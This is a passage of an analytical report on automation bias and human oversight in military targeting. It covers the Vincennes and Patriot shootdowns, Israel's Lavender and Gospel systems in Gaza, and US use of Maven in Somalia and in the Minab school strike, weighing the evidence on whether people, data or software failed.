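The belief that the airliner was an F-14 came from a single reading. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, aircraft answer an electronic query with a code. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but for about 90 seconds his IFF device kept querying the area around the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and got only the ordinary code, but he remained convinced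 that it was an F-14.

He was also the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer might have confused range with altitude, or called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude.

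The air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed the reports to Captain Rogers as fact. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers was busy with the gunboats, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude.

The officers therefore deferred to a colleague rather than to the machine. The admiral at headquarters had no live data link and could not check the identification either. He agreed that the ship could fire if the aircraft ignored a warning, partly because he trusted the capability of Aegis, even though the system had not made the identification.

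*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian. According to the investigation, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied correct data, such as the altitude and the transponder code, but military aircraft can send the same code. The crew of the USS Vincennes acted on a false report when the data that contradicted it were on their consoles. The case therefore differs from experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a correct recommendation.

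The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of its crew judged it to be a commercial flight. The ship's captain saw no threat because the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, it was sending no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Rogers also knew there were no radar signals, but he reasoned that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rogers, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

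Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he censured the air-warfare officer for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked even while climbing. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. A correct altitude would have removed the newest reason to fire, though it would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless.

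Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. His recommendations included an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF device that automatically follows the selected aircraft, and exercises that mix airliners with attackers.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot batteries to defend against ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that Army guidance made automatic mode the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. But in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the system's wrong identification.

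A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both men on board the Tornado.

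The board of inquiry found errors made long before that minute. Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado could meet the criteria. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired automatically.

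Training made a mistake more likely. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

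On 2 April, more people were involved but they made the same kind of mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made soldiers at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The agreement between the three sites was weak evidence if they shared a flaw or influenced one another. Central Command did not explain publicly why all three had mistaken a jet for a missile. Its investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified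 before shootdown*, but the published summary gave no details.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles. A crew told that the system correctly identified 99.975% of friendly aircraft might not have realised that more than half of its missile warnings could be wrong.

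The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, also recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and giving the Tornado a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

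*AI Safety and Automation Bias* places much of the blame on Army doctrine and training. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the way the Army bought the software, with too little contact between users and contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Both explanations seem partly right in the Tornado case. Narrower criteria might have prevented the false warning, and different training might have led the crew to question it. More operator control would have helped only if the crew had other information to check the warning against.

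That affects whether these shootdowns count as automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues say they do, because their definition requires that the operator could have obtained contrary evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check for an IFF response, and the lack of one supported the system's classification. They might have learned more by calling the neighbouring battery, but it is unclear whether an answer would have come within a minute.

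### Telling a good override from a bad one

Petrov's case and the Patriot shootdowns seem to support doubting the machine, while Vincennes seems to support trusting it. An officer needs a way to tell these situations apart before knowing the outcome.

Reasoning from what the enemy is likely to do is not enough. Petrov assumed that a real attack would be larger, while the Vincennes crew had been told to expect an attack that weekend. Earlier radio challenges could also mislead the crew into expecting a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area each week.

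Petrov knew what the computer was reporting and had specific reasons to think it wrong, including his knowledge of the software. The Vincennes officers had no reason to doubt the altitude reading, and those who relied on the petty officer's reports did not look at it. Someone could have noticed this difference at the time by asking what the screen currently showed and why it might be wrong.

Petrov's choice was also easier to correct than Rogers's. If Petrov had been wrong, radar might have shown the mistake within minutes, and the commanders above him had received the alarm anyway. Once Vincennes had fired its missiles, nobody could call them back. However, waiting helps only if it brings better information. Rogers held fire at 20 miles and gained roughly a minute and a half, but the main new information he received in that time was false.

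Neither question would have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had looked at the screen and had no specific reason to doubt what it showed. The people who could have prevented the mistake were mostly those who set the classification criteria, distributed IFF codes and planned the routes of returning aircraft.

### Limits of these cases

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warning signs easier for them to see. In the combat centre of USS Vincennes, the correct altitude was one of many numbers on many screens. The crew were also worried about failing to fire on a real attacker, because an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, the year before.

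Memory is also unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor, but tapes and other evidence showed that it was climbing inside the corridor. One supervisor on Vincennes remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. There is no comparable public recording to check Petrov's account against.

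These cases are also famous because of how they ended. Patriot crews trained to trust their system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Podvig writes that false alarms "happened all the time" in early warning, but few of the officers who handled them became known. Nobody has published how often crews correctly ignored a false warning, or how often they nearly fired on a friendly aircraft. Without those counts, the inquiries can show how a decision went wrong, but not how often that happens or whether crews would do better by trusting the machine more or less.

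The results may carry over poorly to AI that learns from data. The British board could examine Patriot's classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad, and Petrov knew his system's software from working on it. A learned model may have no written rules for an investigator or operator to inspect, and retraining can change which mistakes it makes.

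## Testimony about AI-recommended targets in Gaza

The public evidence of how Israeli military analysts used AI recommendations in the Gaza war, which began in October 2023, is mainly anonymous testimony from people who did this work. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of it. Nobody outside the Israeli military has records comparable to the ship's data tapes that investigators of the Vincennes shootdown could check against the crew's memories.

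Most of the testimony concerns two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, as targets. According to The Washington Post, the former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the system produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes Lavender as giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for similar features in everyone else. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise someone's score. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a person on their list came home.

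### The officers' account

Six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems spoke to +972. They said that in earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes, and an officer first had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it turned to Lavender, which at its peak marked 37,000 people.

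About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They found that 90% were correct about the person's affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the list. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a selection much like an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, he checked only that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice. This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said the latter accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

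The 20 seconds covered only the identification. A strike still needed a check of the expected civilian deaths, although the sources said the army used fixed limits, at times 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. B. also described constant pressure for more targets. On days when the list ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores, and Lavender began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

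Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### The military's reply

The IDF responded in April 2024 with a statement that The Guardian (2024) published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

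A longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which the military last updated in October 2026, sets out what has to happen before a strike:

1. The Gospel may suggest that an analyst look at a particular object. Lavender organises existing intelligence about people and links it together.
2. The analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, including its sources and any other relevant information, and decide whether the target meets the legal definition.
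3. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification.
4. Officers from other professions give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.
5. For each strike, staff must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. They may not do this by category.

Under these rules, neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. Lavender's entries are not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. The IDF says that it regularly updates and verifies the data, and that the tools reduce errors by bringing analysts more of the relevant intelligence.

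Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they did, while the IDF mostly describes what its rules require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the main dispute is about what happens between the machine's initial analysis and the strike.

The accounts contradict each other on whether the software makes predictions about people. The IDF denies that it does, but this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage obtained by +972, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Three people separately described Lavender's scores to the Post.

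### Later reporting

The Post's December 2024 investigation, which drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, found that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said that the requirement fell to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the division responsible for Gaza sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The IDF replied that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

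A former senior official said that senior commanders also could not tell which findings came from an algorithm, and doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commanders received everything in the same form. The commander in the farm case was in a similar position.

Software estimated the civilian harm too. For a campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the unit could send the building to a commander. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 240 phones connect, which gives 24%. If a third of the people still there are children without phones, 360 people remain, or 36%, which is above the limit. The soldier who described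 the method thought it was far too simple.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 add more about scale and pressure than about how analysts reviewed targets. An Associated Press article carried by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its prewar level. That figure covers all uses of the tools, not just targeting. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argued that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026), the article describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the campaign at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets hit and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The IDF has maintained its position, telling The Jerusalem Post after the release of the film *NAZA*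 that highly trained people, not AI, make targeting decisions.

### How far the testimony reaches

The sources' testimony is good evidence that some officers approved targets with hardly any review. The sources had first-hand knowledge, several admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them, and two news organisations heard about the male-only check. But the Post may have interviewed some of the same people as +972, so the reports may not be independent. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, since describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime, according to the Post. But because they are anonymous, nobody else can question them or check where they served.

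The testimony cannot establish how common the practice was. The 20-second figure seems to come from B. alone, yet +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. The timing is also unclear. Some sources said the army approved the list about two weeks into the war and used it more widely some weeks later, while another said mass strikes on junior militants had ended after the first week or two. In *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, Human Rights Watch reported that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

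The IDF's account has a similar weakness. A written procedure is good evidence of what the IDF officially required, but not of whether tired analysts followed it, and the IDF has an obvious interest in the answer. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of Lavender's selections are wrong, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 with no affiliation with Hamas. If the 10% estimate came from a sample of 300 people, chance alone would leave a plausible error rate of about 7% to 14%.

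The error rate also depends on the score threshold. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with the highest scores are misidentified, and the army then adds 500 people with lower scores, 30% of whom are misidentified. The longer list contains 250 errors in 1,500 names, or about 17%. An officer who still assumed the original 10% would underestimate the error rate.

The staff who checked a sample of Lavender's selections reportedly counted a selection as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct selections.

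Even an exact error rate would not give the number of wrongful deaths. The army did not strike everyone on the list, further checks may have removed some errors, and some targets were not at home when the bomb fell. The rate also does not count the other people in the house. Suppose the army strikes 400 of the 1,000 people on a list, including 40 of the 100 listed by mistake, and each strike kills the target and three bystanders. The mistaken strikes kill 160 people. The 360 strikes on correctly identified militants kill 1,080 bystanders, and a perfect classifier would not have prevented those deaths. Whether they were wrongful depends on the military advantage and the precautions taken in each strike.

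### A biased reviewer or a rule to accept

Commentators often cite Lavender as a case of people trusting a machine too much. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), for example, mentions it in a discussion of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues instead attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect".

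They cite the Post for this, but its reporting supports only part of their claim. It shows that some reviews took hours, but that in other cases only the target's sex was confirmed. B.'s figure of 20 seconds could therefore be accurate for some units at some times. The second part of their reading has stronger support, including from +972's own sources, who said that the army approved the list, dropped the requirement to examine the evidence and lowered the threshold when it wanted more targets.

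By that account, B.'s deference to Lavender was not necessarily automation bias, because he knew its reported error rate and was following a rule. Even an analyst who believed Lavender was wrong far more often could pass on its selections, because under the rule she had no grounds to reject a man.

Training such an analyst would not change the result if the rule tells her to check only the person's sex. Suppose 1,000 men are nominated and 100 of the nominations are wrong. One analyst would find 20 of the errors if she examined the evidence, and a better-trained colleague would find 60. If both check only the person's sex, all 100 errors get through with either analyst. If the rule requires them to examine the evidence and lets them reject a weak case, 80 errors get through with the first analyst and 40 with the second.

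The rule followed from the size of the task. With 100 analysts on duty around the clock, spending five hours on each of 37,000 people would take 77 days, while spending 20 seconds on each would take about two hours. Most of this time pressure came from the decision to target every junior member, not from any threat they posed that day. The software still mattered, because the army could hardly have drawn up such a list without it. In +972's follow-up article, the technology reporter Brian Merchant says the problem lies in "what the AI lets militaries do".

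A rule can also contain the same mistake a biased person makes. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so because Lavender was usually right, which is how complacency grows in individual operators. Commanders who applied the result of one sample to lower scores gave the machine more weight than the evidence justified. If they knew that errors would increase and accepted this, they made a choice about civilian lives and might face criminal liability for it.

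The IDF denies that any such rule existed. If that is true, officers who checked only for a man's voice broke standing procedure, and the remedy is supervision and discipline. If commanders authorised the shortcut, they would have to withdraw it and either accept fewer strikes or assign more analysts. If analysts had the time and authority to reject a target but trusted the score over contrary evidence, better training might help. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open, which sources they read and how many men they rejected would do much to show which of these happened.

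## Reported cases from US operations: Somalia, Minab and a Chinese ship

Senior US officials have publicly credited software with helping them choose targets, although they rarely disclose which strikes it affected. Their main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the system identified top-priority targets and helped staff choose weapons in the 2026 war. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources on one screen. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and work that used to take hours or days takes minutes.

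Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. An officer still has to decide whether a point of interest is a target, but may feel that this is already settled when the software suggests a target.

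The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with computer vision software that recognises people and vehicles in drone video. The military first used this software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The early software mostly described what was in a picture, whereas the current system also recommends what to strike. Results from Somalia therefore concern a much narrower tool than the one US forces used against Iran.

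### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
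|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases by finding more targets and by making mistakes about them.

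The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be partly chance. Roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, as did a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would still occur about one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike on a crowded house can change the average.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The looser rules could account for more strikes and more deaths per strike without any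 contribution from software.

The rule changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers about fifteen months under the strict rule and nine under the looser one. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the two years that followed, so that the same rule applied throughout. That would leave even fewer strikes in the first group.

Information about which strikes used Maven is classified. Suppose it supported 30 of the 153 later strikes and halved the deaths in them. At the earlier rate, those 30 strikes would have killed about 12 civilians, so Maven would have prevented about six deaths. The looser rules could easily have hidden a reduction that small. The same figures could hide a modest increase in deaths due to Maven. The Intercept, which published the analysis with Airwars, acknowledged that other factors contributed and called it "nigh impossible"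 to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

The death counts depend on what a researcher accepts as evidence. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives three counts of civilian deaths for the whole US campaign: 5 that US forces have confirmed, at least 91 that Airwars considers confirmed or fairly well supported, and at least 244 that local sources have alleged. Shabibi's analysis gives a minimum of 104 for four years alone, more than the 91 for the entire campaign, so the two counts must use different criteria or come from different stages of the research.

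Airwars says that its analysis found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that claim, but they do not show that Maven increased harm or measure whether anyone deferred to it. To study deference, researchers would need to know what the software flagged in each strike, what else the crew could see and how long they looked.

Shabibi describes one strike in which the software's role is known. In October 2019, US special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a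 second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal error was judging the people in it to be a threat, and Shabibi does not attribute that judgment to Maven. But because of the detection, the commander had to make a decision during the raid that would not otherwise have arisen. A tool can therefore increase the number of hurried judgments people have to make even when its reports are all correct.

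### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

Software was a much larger part of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the sworn declaration that Task & Purpose quoted, the pace was 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 2.9 minutes. The first day was faster, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or less than a minute and a half each.

These averages do not measure how long reviewers spent on each target. If 50 teams worked in parallel, the four-day pace would give each team 144 minutes per target. Staff had also listed many of the targets beforehand. Former military officials told Albergotti that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list compiled over decades. They also said that reviewers normally review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

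The pace can't prove that the review was adequate, either. If each file needs five hours of work, 2,000 files need 10,000 hours, which would take 100 analysts on twelve-hour shifts a little over eight days. A headquarters can manage that if it settles its list a month ahead, but not if it is still adding targets in the last week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

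According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the pace left staff with drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Most of that time pressure came from the US plan, and there was little reason to hurry to strike a building that had stood in the same place for years.

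### How a school became a target

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so what follows comes from satellite images and from what officials have told journalists.

The trouble began with an outdated record in the official US target database, which still listed the school building as a military naval facility. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

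That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that some of the military's target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Outdated records were therefore a known problem long before anyone connected a language model to Maven.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. If they all worked from the same record, the extra reviews would have helped very little.

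Old imagery can't fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that staff used seven-year-old pictures, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall, the play area and the pitch were already there. Either nobody looked at the pictures closely, or those who did saw what the database had led them to expect. These two failures call for different remedies.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on Centcom's list already. These accounts could both be true if Maven gave priority to a site that people had listed years before. In that case, the software repeated a mistake already in its data rather than mistaking the school for a base itself.

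Several checks could still have stopped the strike. Experts told Albergotti that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. It is also unclear whether Centcom requested the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

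According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten to one. Even at ten minutes a target, one person would have needed about 167 hours to review the first day's 1,000 targets, while ten people would have needed about 17 hours each.

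The next step under US doctrine was for a commander to approve the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show what the person knew. A commander who saw a naval facility on a list, with no note from 2019 and no objection from a civilian-harm team, would have had little reason to hesitate.

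The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to programmed coordinates. A crew launching them can't see the building they will hit, much like the F-16 pilot who released satellite-guided bombs through cloud. By the time of the launch, only people outside the crew had the files that could have revealed the school.

### The UN finding

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed at least 156 people at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Most of the dead were children. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives Iranian state media's higher figure of 168, and some American writers have used 175.

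The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It wrote that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, as Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd. Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

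According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The mission described the failure to identify the building as a school as "beyond mere negligence" and the state of mind as recklessness, which did not require it to show that anyone wanted to kill children.

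The mission asked US officials for information and meetings but got no reply, so it based its finding on what an outsider could establish, such as how visible the school was and what kind of missile hit it. This is strong evidence that a reasonable check would have revealed the school, but much weaker evidence about which person or program failed to check.

### Who or what failed at Minab

Early reports mostly held that the software was not to blame. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have been the result of new technology. A week later, Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Much of what they told him concerned how such a target would normally pass through the system, so it is better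 evidence of usual practice than of what happened in this case.

Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is true of a program set up to search for schools and compare images, but not necessarily of Maven as it was running in February, which had the site in its data and gave no warning.

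In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof blames institutions. She points out that under President Biden the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and that it then abolished their positions. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. People evidently made this kind of error often before they had Maven.

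Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, months after both articles, drew on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. These officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline presents this as the Pentagon blaming AI, which goes well beyond his article.

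If the report about Centcom's staff is right, they made an omission error by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that a person or system had checked. Most discussion of AI targeting concerns people who accept a machine's wrong recommendation. A missing warning can do just as much damage, and it leaves nothing on the screen to question. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. But if Maven had no function for issuing such alerts, the staff were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

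It's unclear how many people held this belief, whether any of them handled the Minab file, and where they got the idea. If an instructor or a manual told them that Maven would catch old data, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the training. If they assumed it because the program seemed capable, automation bias is the better description.

The four possible failures are easier to tell apart by asking what would have happened if each one had gone right.

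- Bad data: with a correct entry in the database, the school would have come off the target list, according to the experts Albergotti interviewed. This is the best-supported cause.
- Machine error: Maven seems to have processed a wrong record as designed. A version that compared records with recent images might have caught the problem, and Palantir added a function of that kind after the strike.
- Deference: a reviewer who distrusted the label and looked for recent evidence could have found the school in minutes. Reviewers may have deferred to the database, to Maven or to each other, and the public reports do not separate these.
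- Command policy: leaders chose the pace, left vetting optional and cut the civilian-harm staff. A slower first day or a working civilian-harm team would have given someone a better chance of noticing.

Any of these might have been enough to save the school, so the argument over "the" cause is partly about who should answer for it. Semafor and Crootof's article in Lawfare can be right that people and institutions failed, and Bloomberg's sources can also be right that some of those people trusted Maven too much. The clearest conflict is between the claim that AI had no part in it and later reports that Maven recommended the site.

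Fixing one failure could also have helped less than it seems, because an order to verify every target would achieve little without analysts to carry it out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

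### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry should be able to settle much of this, because investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a first version in April 2026, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Centcom has held that version since then. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

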